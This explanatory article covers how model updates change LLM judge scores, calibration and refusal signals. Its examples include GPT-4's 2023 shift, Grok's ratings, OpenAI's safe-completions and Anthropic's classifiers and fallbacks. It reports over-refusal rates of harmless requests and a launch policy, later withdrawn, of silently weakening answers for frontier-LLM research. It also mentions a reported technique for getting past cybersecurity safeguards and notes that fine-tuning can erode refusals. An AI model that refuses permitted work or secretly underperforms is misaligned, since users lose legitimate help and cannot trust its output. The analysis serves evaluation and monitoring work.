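A new version might score a proposal differently simply because it has more information about the subject or because its training data included the finished paper. When prompted to identify the paper behind a proposal, Qwen 3.6 succeeded for 29% of the proposals and Qwen 3.5 for 12%.

Zhang and Yang tested this explanation by giving both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of facts about each proposal, extracted by a model from a third family. The lists narrowed the gap between versions by only 0.06 SD, which is consistent with no effect, and the data rule out a reduction of 0.143 SD or more. General facts about the research field, with nothing specific to the proposal, narrowed the gap at least as much. The small effect therefore seems to come from adding any list to the prompt, regardless of its contents.

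The researchers also tried lists of defects, which narrowed Qwen's gap. They found no effect in a repeat with Mistral that they had planned in advance. It remains unclear whether expert notes would work better. The fact lists deliberately avoided evaluation and matched only about 5% of the weaknesses human reviewers found, while the defect lists matched 29%.

A further analysis suggests that the versions' explanations often differed in substance. Another model compared the old and new explanations for proposals whose score had moved by at least one point. It classified them as the same assessment with a different number in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. No person checked these classifications, so the percentages are rough.

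### What recalibration repaired

Zhang and Yang next tried to convert old scores to the new scale with a straight-line formula:

new score = a × old score + b

They fitted a and b on 24 anchors and required the formula to remove at least two thirds of the average gap on other proposals. It failed for both models they tried. For Qwen, it turned a gap of 0.18 SD in one direction into a gap of 0.20 SD in the other. For Gemma, it increased the gap from 0.06 SD to 0.74 SD. Gemma 3 had given every anchor a score between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to determine the slope a.

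The formula worked better for Qwen with a more representative sample. With 40 or 80 proposals drawn at random from the wider pool, it typically removed 76% to 81% of the average gap. For Gemma, it still missed the two-thirds target in 77% of trials with 80 proposals. Gemma 4 was 0.80 SD stricter than Gemma 3 on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 SD more lenient on those they had rated highest, so adding or subtracting a constant can't correct both.

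Individual scores were much harder to repair than averages. For both Qwen and Gemma, the formula removed less than 8% of the variation in the gap from one proposal to another, even when the researchers fitted it on the full pool.

### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang used these results to develop an audit that users can run on anchors before deploying a new version. The audit takes about 200 model calls and first checks for a loss of resolution. If more than half of the new scores share one value, or the scores barely separate sound anchors from flawed ones, the user should not deploy the new version.

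The audit then compares the two versions' rankings. If they differ more from each other than each version's ranking differs between repeat runs, the user should rescore the items with the new version or keep the old one. If the ranking has held but the two versions' scores fall on opposite sides of the acceptance threshold for more than 10% of anchors, the user should recalibrate.

The researchers fixed these limits after seeing most of their data, so they needed new models for a fair test. They chose two dated OpenAI snapshots, GPT-5.4 from March 2026 and GPT-5.5 from April. On the anchors, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter but still separated sound proposals from flawed ones. With an acceptance threshold of 6, the two versions gave different accept-or-reject decisions on 12.5% of the anchors, so recalibration was needed under the audit.

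Both versions then scored 220 other proposals. The gap grew to 0.73 SD, and disagreement at the threshold rose to 33%. Recalibrating with the anchors cut the disagreement to 19%. Some of what remained is probably noise, since 18% of the proposals in GPT-5.5's top 30% changed between two of its own runs, compared with 27% between versions.

The researchers applied only the audit's limits for lost resolution and for disagreement at the threshold. Comparing rankings would have given a different answer. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 agreed at 0.85 on the anchors, while each agreed with itself at 0.89 or above, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Under the ranking rule, the user should therefore rescore. The three open-model replacements also fail the ranking test, including Qwen, which Zhang and Yang treat mainly as a shift. Because the rule flags every replacement tested, it is of limited use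 unless it allows for small reorderings.

The anchors also overstated Gemma's shift (0.30 SD, against 0.11 SD in the wider pool) and understated GPT-5.5's. Results from one task may not apply to another, since Qwen's shift almost disappeared when the models reviewed code. The study covered three open-model replacements and two pairs of commercial models, which is enough to show that these problems can occur, but not how often a typical update causes each one.

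### Stated confidence and token probabilities in newer models

A new version can also change which signal is worth using. The usual advice for models that grade text has been to prefer token probabilities over stated confidence. G-Eval, a common method, asks the model for a rating and then averages the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) compared this method with stated confidence on news summaries that experts had rated.

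Across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, stated confidence agreed better with the experts in each newer version, while G-Eval's agreement rose and fell. On the more subjective questions, G-Eval held up better with the two older models, and stated confidence held up better with the two GPT-5 models.

This is a good reason to test the old advice again, but weak evidence for a general reversal. All four models come from one company. Hsiao's recommended prompt also adds a warning about overconfidence and an instruction to argue both sides before deciding, so the comparison is between two complete methods rather than the signals alone. Agreement with experts also does not measure calibration.

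Hsiao measured calibration separately, on 2,700 judgments about whether a source document supported a claim. The table shows the calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence, first with a basic prompt and then with the two added instructions. Balanced accuracy is the average of two accuracies, one on supported claims and one on unsupported claims.

| Model | Balanced accuracy, basic prompt | ECE, basic prompt | ECE, added instructions |
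|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 0.080 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.7% | 0.112 | 0.044 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.4% | 0.097 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3% | 0.127 | 0.091 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.3% | 0.084 | 0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.9% | 0.091 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5% | 0.102 | 0.081 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.7% | 0.177 | 0.135 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 0.131 | 0.112 |

Accuracy hardly changed from version to version, but newer versions were often worse calibrated. With the added instructions, Sonnet 4.6 had more than twice the calibration error of Sonnet 4.5, although its balanced accuracy was slightly higher (82.7% against 82.0%). Sampling error probably doesn't explain the difference of almost five points in calibration error, because when Hsiao repeated part of the study on other items, the estimated effects of the prompt on calibration moved by at most 1.6 points.

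The effect of a prompt can also change with the model version. The added instructions lowered balanced accuracy by an average of 1.8 points in the older models, from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and raised it by 0.7 points in the newer ones.

Some users have lost access to token probabilities. Hsiao reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro returned them but that Google withdrew them from Gemini 3.0 Pro onward. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave probabilities for up to 20 alternative tokens at each position, GPT-5 gave none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 give up to five, only in some configurations. Anthropic's Claude models have never returned token probabilities. If a new model no longer returns them, a user whose rule depends on them can't recalibrate the rule and has to rebuild it on another signal.

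A newer version can also do worse at a task that users had tested an older version on. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, found that simulated survey answers from Llama 3.3 correlated in the right direction for 10 of 14 pairs of questionnaires, compared with 13 for both Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. They consider a sample this small only indicative.

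### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In these comparisons, users could at least tell from the new version number that the model had changed. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early study of change under an unchanged name, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT.

GPT-4 answered far fewer questions in June than in March. Its direct answers to 100 sensitive questions fell from 21 to 5, while GPT-3.5's rose from 2 to 8. On 1,506 opinion-poll questions, GPT-4's response rate fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. Its refusals also became less informative. In one example, the March refusal included a paragraph of explanation, while the June refusal contained only an apology and a statement that the model could not help.

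GPT-3.5 kept answering nearly all the poll questions, but 27% of its answers changed between March and June. Chen and colleagues ran each version twice to measure how much its answers varied at random. The two March runs differed on 2.8% of questions and the two June runs on 7.0%, so randomness accounts for only a small part of the change.

The dispute about the study was over what had become worse. On a set of programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran directly and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version added formatting marks around its code, and once the researchers removed them, 70% of its answers passed. The code had improved, but software that ran the model's replies unedited would have failed far more often.

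Another widely discussed result came from asking GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. The first version of the paper tested it only on primes. A critique published in July 2023, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, argued that the model's behavior had changed but that there was no evidence it had become less capable. The critics tested the models on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. On that evidence, both versions were guessing, and the original test had counted only guesses of "prime" as correct.

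Chen and colleagues later used 500 primes and 500 composites, and accuracy still fell from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the June version. The choice of composites probably explains much of the disagreement with the critics, who excluded numbers with a factor below 30. A random selection like the one in the revised paper consists mostly of numbers divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which the March version could identify when it wrote out its steps. The June version skipped the steps even when the prompt asked for them, and its replies averaged 4 characters, down from 638 in March. It may still be able to work through the steps with a different prompt, so the drop is weak evidence of lost ability.

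James Zou, one of the study's three authors, told Scientific American that it was hard to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse. That question may matter little to someone who has built a product around the old behavior. Even the critique *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* points out that a change in behavior can break existing prompts and software just as a loss of capability can.

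### One claim rated on four dates

In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) studied more recent changes of this kind by asking models from four companies to rate the scientific reliability of a statement from 0 to 100, in four rounds between October 2025 and February 2026. The statement used ideas from evolutionary biology to argue that migration erodes the benefits of solidarity within ethnic groups, a conclusion that mainstream biologists reject. The researchers used both the companies' websites and their application programming interfaces (APIs), which let software send requests directly.

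They also included two control statements, one that biologists accept and one that biologists reject. In every round, average ratings stayed at 95 to 100 for the accepted statement and 0 to 5 for the rejected one, so the models could use the scale properly in clear cases. Ratings from Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI, changed sharply for the disputed statement.

| Date | Grok version | Average rating, website | Average rating, API |
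|---|---|---|---|
| October 27 to November 3, 2025 | Grok 4 | 33.2 | 24.8 |
| November 8 to 11, 2025 | Grok 4 | 71.0 | 24.8 |
| November 23 to 24, 2025 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 71.7 | 74.8 |
| February 14 to 15, 2026 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.5 | 75.0 |

In the first round, the website's ratings ranged from 10 to 92, with a standard deviation of 30.6, so the average of 33.2 means little. A week or two later, the standard deviation was 2.0. A drop that large, along with the jump in the average, is hard to explain by chance. Because the API ratings did not change, xAI had probably altered something specific to the website.

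Scarso and colleagues found no official notice of a change. They note that on November 7 Musk had shared a post citing sources inside xAI about an update to Grok's system prompts. The website may also have switched to a different model, since Grok 4 Fast averaged 70.0 through the API later that month, very close to the website's new figure.

The February average is also misleading because the website returned 0 in 13 of 15 runs. It returned 42 in one of the other two, and 40 followed by a 0 in the other. The researchers interpret the zeros as a malfunction, partly because Grok's reasoning modes on the same website gave moderate ratings and never returned 0. Whatever the cause, the system called Grok 4.1 Fast rated the claim at 75 through one interface and usually at 0 through the other.

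Other gaps were smaller and went in both directions. In early November, GPT-4.1 averaged 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the website. In February, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the website, while GPT-5.2 gave almost the same rating through both. A website may add its own system prompt, search tools and safety checks, or send requests to a different version of the model. A company that tests a model through the API therefore can't assume its employees will see the same behavior on the website.

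Some API ratings also changed between rounds. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 63.3 in the first round and 40.0 in the third, although the researchers requested it under the same identifier each time. GPT-4.1's API average barely changed, from 34.7 in the second round to 34.5 in the third.

Two models sometimes refused to rate the disputed statement, and the refusals disappeared in later versions. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on the website but rated the statement 25 every time through the API. Opus 4.6 rated it 15 on the website. Scarso and colleagues also cite Opus 4.5, which did not refuse through the API, but neither had Opus 4.1, so that result does not show a change.

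GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 API runs in November and 3 of 20 in February, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its successor, GPT-5.2 Chat, refused in none of 20 runs. If the two models were equally likely to refuse, all three February refusals would come from the older model about one time in nine. Including the November refusals, the chance that all nine would come from the older model is about 2%. The decline is therefore probably real, but the evidence is much weaker than for Claude. Both cases also involve a single statement and a prompt that demanded a bare number, so they don't show that the newer models refuse less in general.

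### A month of daily judgments

Tests run weeks or months apart make it hard to tell when a change happened or how long it lasted. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, used five chatbot configurations every day from September 13 to October 12, 2026: Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and two effort settings of Claude Opus 5.

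Each chatbot judged the long-term effect of 40 actions by US presidents and 15 imaginary reforms. For the presidents' actions, the chatbots gave a score from −5 to +5, a confidence from 1 to 5 and a short comment. For the reforms, they gave a score from 1 to 5 and similar details. Vasilyev sent every prompt twice in a row each day, in new chats, which gave a daily measurement of noise.

Two runs on the same day differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.39 points on the actions for Claude and Gemini, and by 0.55 for Mistral. Runs on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more. Vasilyev attributes most of this increase to the order of the items, which changed each day but was the same for both runs on a given day. For most of the chatbots, runs 25 days apart differed by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more than runs one day apart. Scores from different chatbots on the same day usually differed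 by 0.67 to 0.88 points, so in most cases switching to another provider changed the scores more than waiting 25 days.

Against this fairly steady background, three changes stood out.

| Chatbot | Dates in 2026 | What changed | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | September 15, 16, 18, 19 and 21 | More neutral scores and lower confidence | Unknown; ended when Anthropic released Opus 5.5 |
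| Claude Sonnet 5 | September 18 to 21, 23 and 24 | Longer comments and lower scores for reforms | A different model or configuration under the same name |
| Mistral | From September 27 | Lower confidence, milder scores and much longer comments | The account's move to a new version of the service |

Mistral's change was the largest. Its average confidence in its scores for presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92, and every daily average after the change was lower than any before it. The scores also moved toward zero, and the average comment on an action grew from 31 to 90 characters. Two runs on the same day differed less after the change than before, so extra randomness can't explain the shift.

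Mistral had announced that it was moving accounts to a new interface in stages. It documented that the old Think mode was based on the Magistral models, but not which model powered the new one. In the interface, Vasilyev saw that a privacy mode had been renamed and, a day later, that the separate Think option was gone.

The evidence for Sonnet comes from its stated knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Vasilyev asked the Claude models for this date each day. Sonnet 5 usually answered January 2026, but on six days it answered August 2026. On those days, its comments were about 16% longer, it gave the reforms an average score of 3.41 instead of 3.67, and it rated them as less disputed among experts.

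Models can be wrong about their own cutoff, so the answer alone would be weak evidence. But the comments and ratings changed on the same days, including a return to normal on September 22, between two groups of unusual days. The strength and confidence of Sonnet's scores for presidential actions did not change significantly, so a user who tracked only those would have missed the change.

The cutoff that Opus 5 reported gave no such clue because it stayed the same throughout. On the five unusual days, Opus 5 scored 8% of actions at one effort setting and 14% at the other as having no material effect, compared with less than 3% on other days. Its confidence in its scores for the actions fell by 0.4 to 0.5 points. Both settings changed at the same time, which suggests a shared cause.

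Vasilyev chose these five days after looking at the data, which makes an unusual pattern easier to find. So he also compared all the days before Opus 5.5's release with all the days from the release onward, a division that did not depend on the scores. Eleven of 12 measures still differed by more than chance would normally produce. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 did not change during the month.

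These political judgments have no answer key, so the study can't show whether Mistral's lower confidence was better justified. But a user who kept only judgments with a confidence of 4 or 5 would almost certainly have had far fewer after September 27.

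## How the meaning of a refusal changes

Unlike a confidence score, a refusal has no number attached, so a user can't see it change. An update can change how often a model refuses harmful or harmless requests without changing the wording of its refusals.

Suppose a company's chatbot receives 10,000 requests a week and 1% of them are harmful. The old model refuses 90% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones. The new model refuses the same share of harmful requests but only 0.2% of harmless ones.

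| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (of 100) | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless requests refused (of 9,900) | 198 | 20 |
| Share of refusals that concern harm | 31% | 82% |

The company also suspends any account with three refusals in a month. If every harmless request has the same independent risk of refusal, a user who sends 100 of them a month has a 32% chance of suspension under the old model and a 0.1% chance under the new one. Someone who sends five harmful requests a month will almost certainly be suspended under either model. The update has made the rule much fairer without anyone editing it. The reverse update would cause the company to suspend about a third of harmless users who send 100 requests a month.

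A nurse who asks about overdoses, or an engineer who tests security software, will get far more mistaken refusals than most users, so the rule may still suspend them after the update.

### Partial answers in place of refusals

An update can also change what the model does instead of refusing. OpenAI used to train its ChatGPT models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the intent a request suggested. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same sensitive technical information. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. Its refusals therefore reflected the wording of a request as well as the danger of answering it.

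For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a method called safe-completion training, which judges the answer rather than the request. In the supervised step, a model receives each request together with the written safety policy for that topic, then reasons and answers. After a second model has filtered out unsafe answers, training uses the remaining examples without the policy text, so that the new model learns to apply the policy from memory. It learns three ways to respond:

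- a direct answer, when the request is harmless
- a safe-completion, which gives general guidance without operational detail, when the topic is restricted but not forbidden
- a refusal with a short reason and some alternatives, when even a partial answer would be unsafe

In the reinforcement learning step, one reward model scores the response for safety (s) and another scores it for helpfulness (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

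r = h × s

A severe violation of the policy gets a safety score of 0, and a borderline one gets a score between 0 and the maximum. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a safer alternative or a well-explained refusal. The following invented scores show which responses the formula rates highest when a full answer would be dangerous.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
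| Full answer with dangerous detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-sentence refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with a reason and alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| General answer without operational detail | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

A one-sentence refusal was the correct response under the old training. The new training rewards it only slightly more than the dangerous answer, which pushes the model away from it.

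OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behavior at the same time. The test used to be whether the user was seeking advice for wrongdoing, and it is now whether the response would make wrongdoing materially easier. The model should still refuse if the user states a clear intent to cause harm, even if it could otherwise give the information. A refusal from GPT-5 should therefore mean that the model found no safe way to help or that the user stated a harmful purpose, which is a narrower meaning than a refusal from o3 had.

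To isolate the effect of the training method, Yuan and colleagues built two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four responses to each, and had a reasoning model grade the results. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests, which could serve legitimate or harmful ends, and about as safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. On malicious requests, its safe responses scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale that gives a bare refusal the lowest score. It was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behavior, but the researchers think the additional failures were probably mild.

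In another comparison, GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and by 10 on malicious ones. The two models differ in many ways besides the training method, so that method may not account for the whole gain.

The automated helpfulness scores are somewhat biased toward the new method, because the grading scale rewards the same behavior as the training. Human reviewers provide a more independent test, since they did not see OpenAI's policy. Three to five reviewers compared each pair of responses on 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior.

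| Comparison | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Test model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Test model, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The mistakes also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses could have caused moderate or severe harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

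### What a search for refusal phrases misses

A simple way to count refusals is to search replies for phrases such as "I can't help with that". This works tolerably well when a model either answers or refuses, but not when it gives partial answers. That could be a problem if a company uses the method to compare how a model with refusal training and its safe-completion successor respond to the same 100 sensitive requests.

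| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Full answers | 40 | 25 |
| Partial answers without an apology | 0 | 35 |
| Partial answers that open with an apology | 0 | 20 |
| Refusals | 60 | 20 |
| Refusals according to the phrase search | 60 | 40 |

The new model gives fewer full answers than the old one, but the company sees refusals fall by a third and may conclude that the new model is more permissive. The search counted 35 partial answers as ordinary replies and 20 as refusals, even though both groups may offer the same amount of help.

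Yuan and colleagues print a GPT-5 response that opens with an apology, then gives general guidance and offers further help. A phrase search would put it in the same category as o3's one-sentence refusal. The wording of refusals can also change for other reasons, as it did in 2023, when GPT-4's refusals shrank to a bare apology.

A better count sorts replies into full answers, partial answers and refusals. The company would have to sort the old model's replies the same way to compare the two models. Readers know to look elsewhere after an outright refusal, but they may mistake a partial answer for a complete one if its omissions aren't stated.

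### Refusals from a separate classifier

Some refusals contain no text to search. Anthropic runs safety classifiers alongside many of its Claude models, and these can stop a request before the model writes anything or partway through its reply. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback*, the API then returns a response with the status code of a successful request and a `stop_reason` of "refusal". The `stop_details` field gives a category and a short explanation. Anthropic warns that the explanation's wording is not stable, so software should display it but not search it for particular words.

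| Category | What the request might involve | Charged if refused before any output |
|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Help with cyberattacks | No |
| `bio` | Help with biological harm | Yes |
| `frontier_llm` | Help with building competing AI models | Yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Making the model write out its internal reasoning | Yes |
| `general_harms` | Other areas of Anthropic's usage policy | No |
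| null | No named category | No |

These categories support very different conclusions about a user. A `frontier_llm` refusal enforces a restriction in Anthropic's commercial terms. A `reasoning_extraction` refusal often comes from the customer's own software, such as a system prompt that tells the model to fill in a "reasoning" field before it answers. Every user of that software could then get refusals, and a rule that suspends accounts after three refusals would punish people for a prompt they never saw. The other four named categories target harmful requests, but Anthropic warns that legitimate work can trigger them too.

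The null value is permanent and does not indicate missing data. Software that detects refusals by looking for a category will miss these cases, so it should check `stop_reason` first.

Claude can also decline a request in its own words. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists these replies separately because they arrive as ordinary text. It also lists a third type of refusal, in which a request fails an input check and returns an error code. In 2025, Anthropic told developers that future API versions would use the `stop_reason` value for every type of refusal, but the current documentation still describes three formats.

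Counting refusals by `stop_reason` misses those the model writes, and searching for refusal phrases misses those from the classifier. If an update shifts some refusals from the model to the classifier, both counts will change sharply even if the same requests go unanswered. Monitoring only for errors misses both kinds of refusal, and in batch jobs a classifier refusal appears as a succeeded result.

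### Changes to the format during 2026

When Anthropic introduced classifier refusals with the Claude 4 models in 2025, the response contained no category or explanation. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record later changes to the refusal signal.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| May 28 | Anthropic documents `stop_details`, with the categories `cyber`, `bio` and null |
| June 2 | Anthropic stops charging for refusals that arrive before any output |
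| June 9 | Claude Fable 5 adds `reasoning_extraction` and an optional fallback, which sends refused requests to another model |
| July 24 | A default setting chooses the fallback model according to the refusal category |
| September 24 | Anthropic resumes charging for refusals before output in `bio`, `frontier_llm` and `reasoning_extraction` |

Software written in May would have been built for only two named categories, while the current documentation lists five. New categories can also change the meaning of old values. If some refusals that used to return null now return `general_harms`, null now covers a narrower set of requests.

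The charges give customers a small clue about accuracy. Anthropic says it charges for refusals in the three categories where it measures low volumes of false positives, meaning harmless requests that the classifier blocks. But a low volume can still be a large share of a category's refusals, such as 10 out of 20. Customers would need to know that share to understand what a refusal means.

Anthropic changed its policy on the `frontier_llm` category after the launch of Fable 5. At launch, the policy was to identify requests aimed at developing frontier language models and make the model less effective at them without notifying the user. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reports that the company apologized after an outcry and said it would make these safeguards visible. While the limit was hidden, the absence of a refusal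 did not mean the model was working at full capability, so a researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the question was too hard for the model or Anthropic was limiting the model.

### New classifiers behind the same model name

Anthropic updated Fable 5's classifiers twice in the model's first two months. *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, the launch announcement, said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. The rate varied widely by topic, because Anthropic had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. A biology student could therefore infer little from a refusal except that the question was about biology.

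The first change followed a report from Amazon researchers of a way past the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A programmer who came back to Fable 5 in July should therefore have treated a `cyber` refusal as weaker evidence that a request was dangerous than in June.

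Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and it made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model. A refusal inside this margin means only that the request did not look clearly safe.

The second change went in the opposite direction. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules for its biology classifier with expert advice, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Suppose 10 of every 100 earlier fallbacks involved requests that Anthropic still wants to block, and the new classifier catches all 10. Only 15 fallbacks would remain, so the share Anthropic considers justified would rise from 10% to 67%, even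 though the category is still called `bio`.

In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and changed the cybersecurity safeguards again. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its programming tool, Claude Code, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Anthropic describes this as a reduction in false positives, but part of it comes from a change in policy, which now allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities but still forbids it to write code to exploit them. A `cyber` refusal would therefore mean something different under the new policy even if the classifier made no mistakes, because fewer kinds of request are forbidden.

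In the system card for Fable 5.1, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic says that the new safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, a less capable model. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users already wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of safeguard interventions.

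### When another model gives the answer

With the fallback option, a customer may never see the refusal. If the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the API runs the same request on another model, such as Opus 4.8, and returns that model's answer. The final `stop_reason` is the normal "end_turn" and `stop_details` is null, so even a program that checks for refusals detects nothing unusual. Evidence of the fallback is in three other places.

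| Part of the response | What it contains after a fallback |
|---|---|
| `model` | The name of the model that answered |
| `fallback` block in `content` | The names of both models and the refusal category |
| `usage.iterations` | A record of each attempt, with the fallback marked `fallback_message` |

For about an hour after a fallback, the API can send the rest of the conversation straight to the second model, which Anthropic calls sticky routing. These responses have no `fallback` block because no classifier refused anything on those turns. If the first of ten turns triggers a fallback and the other nine go straight to the second model, the conversation contains one refusal and ten answers from the second model. Customers can count refusals from the blocks, but they need the `model` field and the record of attempts to tell which model answered.

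When a reply is streamed, its text arrives as the model produces it. If the classifier interrupts Fable 5 partway through, the fallback model continues from the text already sent. Fable 5 is already listed as the author in the opening message, so a log that records the name only at the start attributes the rest of the reply to the wrong model.

The number of visible refusals can depend on how busy the service is. If the fallback model is overloaded or the customer has reached its usage limit, the API returns the original refusal. Refusals may therefore rise suddenly at busy times even if users are asking the same kinds of questions.

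A hidden change of model also affects other signals, such as stated confidence. A company that has set a confidence threshold for Fable 5 will unknowingly apply it to values from Opus 4.8. The affected requests are mostly about security and biology, so any resulting errors could be concentrated in those areas.

Organizations that test models have had to decide how to score answers that come from a fallback model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The company included those answers, so its score for Fable 5 reflects both models. Vals AI, another testing company, published two sets of scores, one that included the fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. It found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology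 and cybersecurity questions.

Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 uses both approaches. On a test of computer use, both models scored zero on any task where the safeguards intervened. Fable 5 also scored zero on such tasks in a test of business workflows. On the other tests, an Opus model completed the affected tasks. A difference in score between the two versions can therefore come from their abilities, how often the classifiers intervened, or the ability of the Opus model.

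### Unnecessary refusals across versions

System cards also report how often the model itself refuses harmless test requests. The first three figures below come from *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5. The others come from *Section 8*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access model.

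| Model | Harmless requests refused | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 0.13% | Opus 4.5 card |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05% | Opus 4.5 card |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.23% | Opus 4.5 card |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.71% | Mythos Preview card |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.41% | Mythos Preview card |
| Mythos Preview | 0.06% | Mythos Preview card |

The rates sometimes rise from one version to the next. Opus 4.5 refused harmless requests more often than Opus 4.1, mainly on subjects such as chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Anthropic changed the test before the April card, adding a category for illegal drugs and rearranging others. The rise from 0.23% for Opus 4.5 to 0.71% for Opus 4.6 may therefore come partly from the new test, and comparisons within one card are more reliable.

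All of these rates are below 1%, but the differences matter when harmful requests are rare. In the April tests, Opus 4.6 responded safely to 99.27% of harmful requests and Mythos Preview to 97.84%. If every safe response were a refusal and 1% of requests were harmful, about 59% of Opus 4.6's refusals would be of harmful requests, compared with 94% of Mythos Preview's, because the rate of refusing harmless requests fell from 0.71% to 0.06%. Real traffic would give different figures, since some safe responses are partial answers and the harmless test requests deal with sensitive subjects.

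The rate for harmful requests has little effect on that share but a large effect on what an answer means. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that safe responses to harmful requests rose from 97.27% with Opus 4 to 98.76% with Opus 4.1. The rate of unsafe responses therefore fell by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%. After the update, an answer from the model was stronger evidence that the request was acceptable.

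Overall rates can also hide opposite changes on particular topics. Mythos Preview did slightly worse than Opus 4.6 on harmful requests almost entirely because of illegal drugs, where it failed more than 25% of the time, compared with less than 5% for Opus 4.6. On cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Whether a refusal from Sonnet 5 is better evidence of harm than one from Sonnet 4.6 depends on the size of the two changes and on how common malicious requests are.

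Refusal rates for the model itself do not measure how often its classifiers block requests. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports very low rates of unnecessary refusal on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. But Fable 5's classifiers blocked almost all biology questions at launch, so a customer who chose it for its low refusal rate in such tests could have found it unusable for biology.

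### Fine-tuning by customers

Customers can also change a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, often without meaning to. Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights as safety training, so it can weaken refusals even when all the new examples are harmless. A customer might train a model on thousands of support conversations in which the assistant always does what the user asks. These examples teach the model about the company's products, but they can also make it more likely to comply in general. The effect depends on the model, the data and the amount of training, so one customer's result is a poor guide to another's.

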